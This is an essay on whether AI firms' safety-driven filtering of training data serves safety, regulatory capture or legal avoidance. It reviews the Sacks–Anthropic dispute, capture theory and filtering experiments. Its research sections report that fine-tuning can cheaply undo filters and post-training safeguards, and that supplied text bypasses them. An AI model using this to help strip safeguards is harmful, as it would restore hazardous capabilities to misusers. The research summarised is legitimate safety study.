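# Safety-driven data cleaning at AI companies as a competitive or regulatory strategy

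## What data cleaning is and what companies are accused of

Safety-driven data cleaning means removing or altering training data to make an AI model less harmful, rather than more capable. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all describe doing some of this in the documents that accompany their models. Critics of these companies, most of whom are discussing safety work in general, argue that such work also benefits the companies by helping them shape regulation, burden rivals and win trust. The same practice could both reduce harm and benefit the company, though much of the public argument wrongly assumes that it can't.

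### The data and the ways of cleaning it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text or other data. In text pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a passage, and a program slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) towards the right answer. The program repeats this over trillions of words, mostly from copies of the public web, but also from books, computer code and scientific papers. This is too much text for staff to read, so developers clean it automatically, using fixed rules, lists of unwanted websites, and classifiers, which are smaller programs that label each document or passage, for example as hazardous or not.

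Data cleaning aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Developers can also train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or filter its answers, but these safeguards leave the knowledge in the model. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can train the refusals away. The amount of knowledge that cleaning keeps out has to be measured by experiment.

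Hazard filtering removes material on dangerous subjects, such as weapons, from training data so that the model does not learn it. A developer worried about biological weapons might list terms that occur in laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens, select every document that contains several of them, have a classifier score each one, and remove those that score above a cut-off. The cut-off is hard to choose because a strict one removes ordinary biology textbooks and a lax one leaves the protocols in. This is the clearest case of cleaning for safety, because the developer risks losing some useful knowledge for no obvious gain in capability.

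Companies have both safety and legal reasons to remove illegal material from training data. The main example is images of child sexual abuse, which developers find by comparing a digital fingerprint of each file with lists of known fingerprints that child-protection organisations keep. Removing these images is safety work by any definition, because it makes an image generator less able to produce more of them. But possessing them is a crime in most countries, so a firm with no interest in safety would remove them too, and their removal tells outsiders little about a firm's priorities.

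Removing personal data is a borderline case of safety cleaning, because it protects both the people described and the company, which is subject to privacy law. Developers search for telephone numbers, addresses and identity numbers, then delete them or replace them with placeholders so that the model cannot repeat them. Developers may also remove copyrighted work, such as pirated books or the sites of publishers who have objected. Authors may well welcome this, but it does not make the model less dangerous, so when a company calls it a safety measure, the term seems to be only a label.

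Quality filtering and deduplication account for much of the cleaning by volume, and developers do them mainly to improve capability. Quality filters discard spam, garbled text and page menus, often with a classifier that favours passages resembling well-edited reference works. They also catch some abusive text. Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same passage, which saves computing time. It also helps with privacy and copyright, because a model is less likely to reproduce a passage word for word after training on it once than after training on it a thousand times. A company can therefore truthfully list these steps in a safety document. Researchers call the worst form of this safetywashing, which means presenting work as a safety advance when it mainly improves capability or reputation.

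When a company says it filters its training data for safety, it could mean any of these practices. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) rarely publish the data an outsider would need to check.

### The accusation and the denial

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Bloomberg's report on the exchange, also quotes Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

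The quarrel appears to have started with a California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly; after the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard, but that Congress moves slowly.

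A week later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller denial, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

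The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups because anyone can check it against the text of the law. The argument from customers is weaker because Amodei's statement treats startups as one group. Startups that build products on Anthropic's models are its customers, but startups that train their own models or give models away are its competitors. Anthropic could have every reason to protect its customers and still want its competitors to do badly.

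Nearly everyone in the dispute had a stake in it, though that doesn't show that any of them was wrong. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys." Hoffman is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs the rival laboratory xAI, sided with Sacks. A venture capitalist who warns that regulation harms startups is defending the kind of company venture capitalists invest in.

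*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports an exchange in August 2026 that began on a podcast, where Sacks again called Amodei's strategy regulatory capture. The investor Gavin Baker also criticised Amodei on the podcast. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Sacks then objected to any dedicated regulator for AI, which he compared to the office that issues driving licences. In September, after Amodei had called on the industry to "pace the frontier" and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed, Sacks extended his criticism to both companies. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory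 capture".

### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of an industry or firm and away from the public interest. Accounts of it usually start with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture".

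In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler asked what an industry would want from the state's power to coerce. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, while a barrier to entry holds its value better. He also expected industries to use the state against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

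A law can favour small firms and still be a product of regulatory capture, which complicates Amodei's defence. Stigler argued that small firms tend to do better out of regulation than their size would suggest, because political decisions reflect firms' political strength as well as their share of output. When the United States rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, yet Stigler still thought the industry had obtained the scheme for itself. Favourable terms for small firms do, however, make it harder to argue that a particular law was meant to crush them.

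SB 53 fits Stigler's model badly in another respect. He described industries acquiring regulation, but most of the industry did not back this bill. Sacks's allegation is closer to what economists call raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage through a burden that falls more heavily on competitors than on oneself.

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) surveyed the later literature and distinguished a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law professor's case against AI-specific legislation, conflates the two in a footnote. Sacks's 2025 complaint concerned a company's influence on state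 legislation, so only the broad sense fits it. But the broad sense covers any successful lobbying, including lobbying for a good law.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter test. An industry must consistently or repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own "intent and action". They write that it is "deeply insufficient" to show that an industry benefits, since the benefit could be an accident or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. They accept that their test will miss some real cases, but think that observers currently err far more by finding capture where there is none.

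Under this definition, it is plausible but unproven that Anthropic's role in SB 53 was regulatory capture. Amodei says his company supported the bill and proposed part of it, but he denies the intent that the definition requires. The main dispute is whether the law moves regulation away from the public interest. In his post, Sacks made a claim about startups but gave no measurements.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new scheme, from weak capture, where special interests reduce a rule's benefit but leave it worth having. Weak capture justifies only improving the rule, though critics of AI regulation tend to treat any sign of capture as a reason to have no rule.

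Regulatory capture can also mean less regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that AI companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some policy goals over others. The first two fears are nearly the opposite of Sacks's, and they apply equally to companies and investors who campaign against new laws.

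### Motive, function and effect

The dispute mixes together three questions about safety work. For data cleaning, the questions are why a firm cleans its data (motive), what the cleaning does for the firm (function), and how it affects rivals and the public (effect).

Suppose a developer removes pathogen protocols from its training data because its researchers fear that a user might build a weapon. Its lawyers can later cite the removal in court, and its sales staff can mention it to a hospital. A legislature then requires every developer to do the same. A small competitor struggles to pay for it, and weapons become somewhat harder to build. In this example the motive is sincere, the practice works, the firm profits, and a rival suffers, but knowing only one of these facts would not be enough to infer the others.

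In his September 2026 post, Sacks moved between the questions of motive, function and effect without saying so. He told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", which is about motive. His evidence, that they face heavy product liability and that customers want reliable models, is about function. His conclusion, regulatory capture, is largely about effect. The evidence is reasonable and shows that caution can be good business, but it cannot show that the caution is insincere, and it has no bearing on whether a rule would harm competitors.

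Academic writers make the same mistake. Stigler held that one should deduce the intended effects of a law from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss describe where that advice led. In 1987, for example, two economists found that workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms and industries in Southern states more heavily, and called the rules predatory. The economist Roger Noll recognized that this reasoning is flawed because every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

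The reverse error is to treat a stated motive as proof of the result. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it satisfied the public's wish for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected them to. An embarrassing email from inside an AI company would likewise be evidence of what its writer wanted or expected, but wouldn't prove that it happened.

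A firm may also have more than one motive. The economic theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" is named after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday liquor sales, Baptist preachers who wanted sobriety and bootleggers who sold liquor illegally. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory usually describes a coalition of separate groups, but it could equally describe one company whose researchers fear misuse and whose policy team is thinking about competitors.

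Rules can also have mixed effects. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: American rules for proving that new drugs are safe and effective, and the bank-safety reforms of 2010. Both may do good on balance, but they impose costs that small firms can't easily bear. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 places to eat.

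### From safety in general to data cleaning

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture seldom mention data cleaning. Sacks's statements concern state laws, a possible regulator and the pace of development. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues most often named agenda-setting (in 15 of 17 interviews), advocacy, and influence over academics, information and the media as channels of influence; training data was not among the most common answers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, counted 249 cases fitting patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles, but the articles dealt with negotiations over the European Union's AI law and three international summits. Somebody may well have accused a company of filtering its data for political gain, but the prominent accusations apply to data cleaning only by inference. That inference also requires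 evidence that the company sought something from others, since a company does not steer regulation just by cleaning its own data.

There are four routes by which cleaning could still bring an advantage:

- **Less legal exposure.** A firm that never trained on illegal or private material has less to answer for in court. This needs no new law, and it may owe more to existing law than to any concern for safety.
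- **Influence on standards.** Dickinson argues that dominant technology companies promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with other designs or fewer resources will struggle to comply. Data filtering could become one of those practices.
- **Burdens on rivals.** Mark Zuckerberg described the mechanism in 2018, in remarks that Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes: a large company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, and a small one just starting out may not. He was talking about social media. Whether a duty to clean data would work the same way depends on what cleaning costs at different sizes.
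- **Reputation.** Customers, recruits and investors may prefer a company that they believe to be careful. They can rarely inspect its training data, so they have to decide how far to believe its own account.

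## What filtering hazardous training data achieves and costs

Researchers have tested whether hazard filtering works by training pairs of models that differ only in whether their data contained hazardous text. If filtering had no effect, a company that advertised it would be offering only the appearance of safety, and the critics' reading would be easy to accept. The results are about data cleaning, so any conclusion drawn from them about a company's motives is an inference.

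### How a filter works

A developer first has to define the unwanted subject, usually by collecting examples of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of how to do this. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-weight models, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They began with 24,453 biology documents that other researchers had gathered as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

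The team next used a language model to extract key terms from the collection, then searched all their training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training set. This text search takes little compute, and it cleared 91.58 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

A classifier then scores the documents that the keyword screen caught, because keywords ignore context. For example, a public-health notice about covering your cough may mention pathogens, but nobody wants to remove it. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, some labelled by experts and some by a language model, to estimate how likely a document was to belong to the unwanted subject.

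The developer must also choose a threshold, the score above which it removes a document. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter. In the last stage of training, which used more specialised text, the keyword screen alone would have removed 9.36 per cent of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 per cent at a threshold of about 0.01 and to 2.02 per cent at 0.5. The right threshold depends on the developer's judgement of how many ordinary biology papers it would give up to keep out one dangerous one.

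Filtering can lose most of its benefit if it misses a lot of hazardous text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered subjects such as virology and cybersecurity out of the training data for models with 800 million parameters. When only half of the data was labelled, a lot of unwanted text stayed in the training data. The filtered models then did about as well on the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model 85 per cent of the way through its training.

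The developer can replace the documents it removes. For some of their models, O'Brien and colleagues added biology documents that the screen had caught but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science in the data about the same. Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, and tests both on the hazardous subject and on unrelated ones. Training from scratch is expensive, so most public experiments use small models.

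### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared six methods of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The least compute-intensive matched documents against a list of names. The most compute-intensive included asking a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge each document against written rules.

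The team had no labelled documents, so they tested the methods on examples a language model had written. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of hazards a method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model that the team had trained for the task scored 0.94 and was cheap enough to use.

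The ranking did not hold up in training. When the team added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier, the filter failed, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial examples. A company could therefore truthfully report that its classifier is 96 per cent accurate on its own test, even if the filter does not lower the trained model's score on hazardous questions.

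The small classifier worked better on its own. The team trained pairs of medium-sized models (Anthropic did not publish their parameter counts) on equal numbers of documents, then tested them on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. Accuracy fell from 33.7 per cent without the filter to 30.8 per cent with it. Scores for general knowledge, science, prose and code did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter thresholds and falling at others.

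Anthropic calls this a 33 per cent reduction, which is correct when scores are measured from chance. That baseline is reasonable because each question has four possible answers, so a model with no knowledge of the subject would still score about 25 per cent by guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it, a drop of 2.9 points, or one third.

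In absolute terms, the change was small. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered model about 8. The drop is several times the stated margin of error (0.4 points on each score), so it is probably real. But the unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with, and two-thirds of that measured knowledge remained after filtering. The team also chose the reported threshold from a range, which may slightly overstate the filter's effect.

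### Resistance to tampering

O'Brien and colleagues published a study in the same month in which they also tried to undo the filter's effects. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These models are weak by commercial standards.

The team found that someone who knows no biology would score 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP by always picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The table compares their strictest filter with Anthropic's.

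| Experiment and test format | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction, measured from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | all of it |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the other two because the models and questions differ. The other two rows describe the same pair of models, where the filter seems to have removed less than half of the knowledge as measured in the multiple-choice format, but all of it as measured in the other format. Some of the knowledge that appears to remain may be skill at multiple-choice tests. The average score on four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 56.05 to 55.53 per cent.

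The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text. A few hundred steps usually remove safeguards that developers add after pretraining, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles also weakened the safeguards that the team had added after pretraining, but had no such effect on the filtered models. This durability is useful for open-weight models, which many organisations fine-tune for innocent reasons.

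The protection looks much weaker when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of this length costs about $50 in computing, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues think is the main obstacle. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its data and questions, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If both Maiwald's and O'Brien's teams are right, a filter would stop most amateurs but only delay a well-organised group.

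A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When the team supplied a summary of the relevant paper with each question, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. This is a serious limit for a model that can search the web. The team replies that a person who can find such material by searching doesn't need the model. That answers only part of the concern, because a model could still explain a technical paper to someone who couldn't understand it alone. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented the models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

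Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with bad requests from almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. The evidence that removing "harmful content" works therefore depends on what kind of content a company removed.

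### Filtering single words, and larger models

Removing whole documents can discard a long, useful article because of one unwanted passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model could read the flagged tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in the other, a blank marker replaced them. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

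A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on data with tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Filtering out whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

The 7,000-fold figure describes how well a model predicts text, not how much effort an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured that effort separately, by fine-tuning the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering brought scores down to around chance, so the practical difference between them may be much smaller than the figures suggest.

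Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, and the most aggressive filters reduced performance on everything. Token filtering also needs accurate labels. The filter became much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced a small number of labelling errors.

The effect of filtering grew with model size, and other teams have since found the same. Roland and colleagues trained language models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on others. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, so chance could have affected the results at those sizes. They speculate that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more of the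 specialised facts that a filter removes. If so, Anthropic's 2.9 points may understate the same filter's effect on a larger model.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which predict sequences of amino acids instead of words. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models achieved 99 per cent of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent on viral ones. One family of viruses accounted for most of the shortfall, and the filter made almost no difference for some others.

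Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance in the largest protein model for about $80. Anyone can download the database the sequences came from, so the difficulty of finding suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues rely on, hardly applies.

No one yet knows whether the trend continues in the most capable commercial models. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from material it looks up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two related open questions: whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. The existing experiments are good evidence that filtering works in small models, but weaker evidence about the models most people use.

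Many of these researchers have an interest in the result. Chen and most of his co-authors worked at Anthropic, Rathi lists it as an affiliation, and it supplied computing for the scaling experiments by Roland and colleagues. EleutherAI would benefit if open-weight models could be made safer. But researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models, helped write both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study, which was much less favourable to filtering. Both found that filtering reduces the targeted knowledge, so company bias probably does not explain that finding.

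### What filtering costs

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, including 0.83 per cent for the classifier. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume for the H100, the run would cost less than $12,000.

The classifier's share of total computing should fall as models grow, because the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, while the computing needed to scan the data depends only on the number of tokens. For a model ten times the size, trained on the same text, the share would drop from 0.83 per cent to about 0.08 per cent. A developer might want a better classifier for such a model, but even one that needed several times as much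 computing would add little to the total.

These percentages leave out the keyword search, which ran on ordinary processors, and the work of the experts who supplied and labelled examples. The experts' work may well cost more than the computing, as the $200,000 spent on WMDP suggests. It is mostly a fixed cost, which matters little to a company training a frontier model but could matter more to a small competitor. A company can also reuse a filter. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the data for its 2025 open-weight model with filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model.

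Filtering becomes expensive when a company wants several versions of a model. A vetted laboratory might need help with virology that the public version should not give, and a company that relies on filtering would have to train two models to serve both. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason, and describes the cost of separate frontier models as prohibitive. Roland and colleagues propose a method that stores each sensitive subject in a removable part of a single model. In their test, one such model replaced five filtered models at a fifth of the training cost. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

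The biggest drawback of filtering is probably that it removes harmless science along with the hazards. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless knowledge in these fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. In the experiments in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the weak filter removes only biology, while the strict one also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science because they contain related knowledge. A company would struggle to sell a general-purpose model without knowledge of these four subjects. Cybersecurity poses a similar problem, since defending a computer system takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

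Standard benchmarks may not reveal this loss because they mostly test common sense and textbook knowledge. A model could pass them and still be much less useful to a working chemist. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that these benchmarks miss. The finding of "no significant drop" therefore applies only to the abilities the researchers tested, which is reassuring for most users but less so for scientists.

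### What else the company gains

Developers already filter their data for quality, and those that score every document can add a score for hazards with little extra engineering. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) describes pretraining filtering as one process that both improves data quality and reduces unwanted content. As the title suggests, the same tools can also suppress information for political reasons.

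Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which careful selection of training data made models more capable. The evidence that hazard filtering does so is much weaker. One of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* averaged 57.88 per cent on the four general benchmarks, against 56.05 per cent for the unfiltered model. Nearly all of the difference came from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, and scores on the other three hardly changed. The difference may be due to chance, and a company that cited it as proof that safety improves capability would be overstating the evidence.

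Quality filters and hazard filters remove some of the same documents, so it is hard to say why a company removed any particular one. A garbled web page about poisons would fail both filters, and the company loses nothing by discarding it. The company gives up data it would otherwise want only when it removes documents that a quality filter would keep, such as an accurate, well-written virology paper.

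Filtering might also help a company offer different products to different customers. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so the developer could add the missing knowledge back later at a reasonable cost. Offering both models could be a sensible safety policy, and the company could also charge more for the fully capable one.

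Hazard filtering is therefore more than a show of safety, at least for scientific knowledge in small models, but its effectiveness does not show that a company adopts it out of concern for safety. A narrow filter uses less than 1 per cent of the computing and barely changes scores on the usual benchmarks, so a company that cared only about its reputation would also have good reason to use one. A broad filter that made a commercial model noticeably worse at chemistry would be much stronger evidence of concern for safety, but none of these experiments shows a company accepting that loss in a product. Choosing not to filter is also weak evidence of indifference, especially for a company that keeps its model's parameters private, because it can screen requests and answers instead.

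## Cleaning data to reduce legal exposure

Data cleaning can reduce a company's legal risk by changing which laws apply to the training data or what an opponent could prove in court.

### Avoiding a law and changing it

In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), the law professor Tim Wu studied programs such as KaZaA, which let people share copyrighted music for free. He treated software design as one way for a group to reduce the burden a law places on it, alongside lobbying and tax avoidance. He started from a simple model in which the expected penalty for breaking a law is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a group can try to lower either one.

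Change mechanisms, mainly lobbying and litigation, lower the penalty by altering the law. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in the early 1990s to regulate dietary supplements like drugs, the industry lobbied Congress, which limited the agency's authority. Avoidance mechanisms lower the chance of punishment without changing the law. Some are plain evasion, such as wearing a mask to rob a bank. Others exploit the gap between a law's purpose and its wording. Wu calls this "avoision", a term from the legal scholar Leo Katz, and gives the example of a pornographer who adds essays on marriage to a book of photographs to get around decency laws.

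Wu classed change as a collective good, since a weaker law helps everyone it covers, including firms that paid nothing towards the lobbying. Avoidance is an excludable good, meaning the firm that pays for it can keep the benefit. An AI company that lobbies for looser copyright rules therefore helps its rivals too, but one that removes risky material from its own data gains an advantage over rivals that have not.

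Wu expected avoidance to matter most to individuals and to large, disorganised groups that could not lobby effectively. The biggest AI companies can afford both avoidance and lobbying.

### Six techniques with a legal use

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply Wu's distinction between avoidance and change mechanisms to six techniques that AI companies present as protecting the public. They class encryption, federated learning and synthetic data as avoidance mechanisms, and open release, evaluations and alignment techniques as change mechanisms. For each, they compare the reason companies give for using it with the legal advantage it can bring.

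Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Privacy laws mostly cover data that identifies people, so companies have argued that encrypted data falls outside them. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used an encryption method to match online advertisements with purchases in shops without showing each other their customers' identities. The method still let Google learn more about what its users bought. Encrypted messaging has another legal benefit, because a company that cannot read its users' messages cannot hand them over to the police.

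Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices, which send back adjustments to the model but not the data. The company can then argue that it never collected the data. Copyright owners also have a harder time finding out what the model learned from. Synthetic data is text or images that a program generates to supplement or replace real ones, and companies promote it as a way to protect privacy and reduce bias.

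The change mechanisms influence future law. Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts many open-source systems. An industry coalition that includes Meta and IBM sought similar exceptions from SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill. Yew and Judge argue that companies call evaluations, which test what a model can do, rigorous when promising to act on the results but immature when legislators propose binding rules. Amodei, for example, argued in 2024 against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" because the science was immature. Alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, can make it unclear which person is responsible for a failure when one AI model supervises another.

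The evidence for these claims is stronger for open release than for alignment. On open release, Yew and Judge cite an exemption that Google requested and the EU granted, though other lobbying or the merits of the case may explain it. On alignment, they cite documents in which the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Anthropic's training method "ensures" that an AI model follows its rules, but this description of a product doesn't show a change in the law.

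Yew and Judge leave aside whether the techniques protect people. They do not discuss hazard filtering, and only one of their six techniques, synthetic data, directly changes what is in a training set. Anyone who cites the paper against removing weapons-related text is extending its argument, and would have to name the law that the removal avoids.

### Replacing real text with synthetic text

Suppose a developer has a collection of patients' letters to their doctors. It trains one model on the letters and uses that model to write new ones that are similar in subject and style but describe no real patient. It then trains its commercial model only on the new letters.

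The developer can now argue that privacy law does not cover the second collection. The law applies when a company collects or processes personal data, but the developer generated these letters, and they identify nobody. Yew and Judge quote a 2020 textbook on synthetic data that says privacy regulations would not apply, and that readers would not need further consent to use the data for a new purpose.

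This argument applies only to the second step. The developer still trained the first model on real letters and needed a lawful basis for doing so. If the first model memorised a patient's details and repeated them, the second collection would contain personal data.

Critics call the equivalent practice with copyrighted work "copyright laundering". A company trains one model on authors' books, has it generate new text, and trains a second model on that text. The second model benefits from the books, but the company can say that it never copied them into that model's training data. The US Copyright Office does not grant copyright to a work without a human author, so no one owns the new text, but the text can still infringe the authors' copyright if it reproduces too much of their books.

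Yew and Judge give the example of Adobe, which advertised its image generator, Firefly, as designed to produce pictures that do not infringe copyright. They write that up to 14 per cent of Firefly's training images may have come from Midjourney, another generator, which had itself learned from real pictures. But Adobe told Bloomberg, which broke the story in 2024, that about 5 per cent of the training images were AI-generated. Either way, Firefly may have learned indirectly from the work of artists who never agreed to this use.

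A recent American ruling suggests that an intermediate step between copyrighted text and training data offers limited protection. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, whose editors write short summaries of points of law called headnotes. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that ROSS did not train on Westlaw's database directly, but hired a contractor to prepare roughly 25,000 training memos that used the headnotes to frame legal questions. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that this was not fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. ROSS argued that the copying was only an intermediate step. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court replied that such copying has to be necessary, and ROSS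 could have used the judges' opinions, which are free.

The comparison with synthetic data is imperfect because the ROSS memos contained the headnotes' own wording, and the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from AI that generates new text. Still, a company that uses a model to reword protected text lightly may gain little legal protection. Keeping only the facts gives it a stronger defence, because copyright does not cover facts.

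### Google and the EU's dataset rules

Article 10 of the EU's 2021 draft AI Act set requirements for the datasets used to train certain AI systems, and Article 64 gave authorities direct access to the data. Yew and Judge report that Google, in its response to the public consultation on the draft, asked the EU to prioritize privacy techniques such as federated learning and warned that developers who used them would find it hard to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements".

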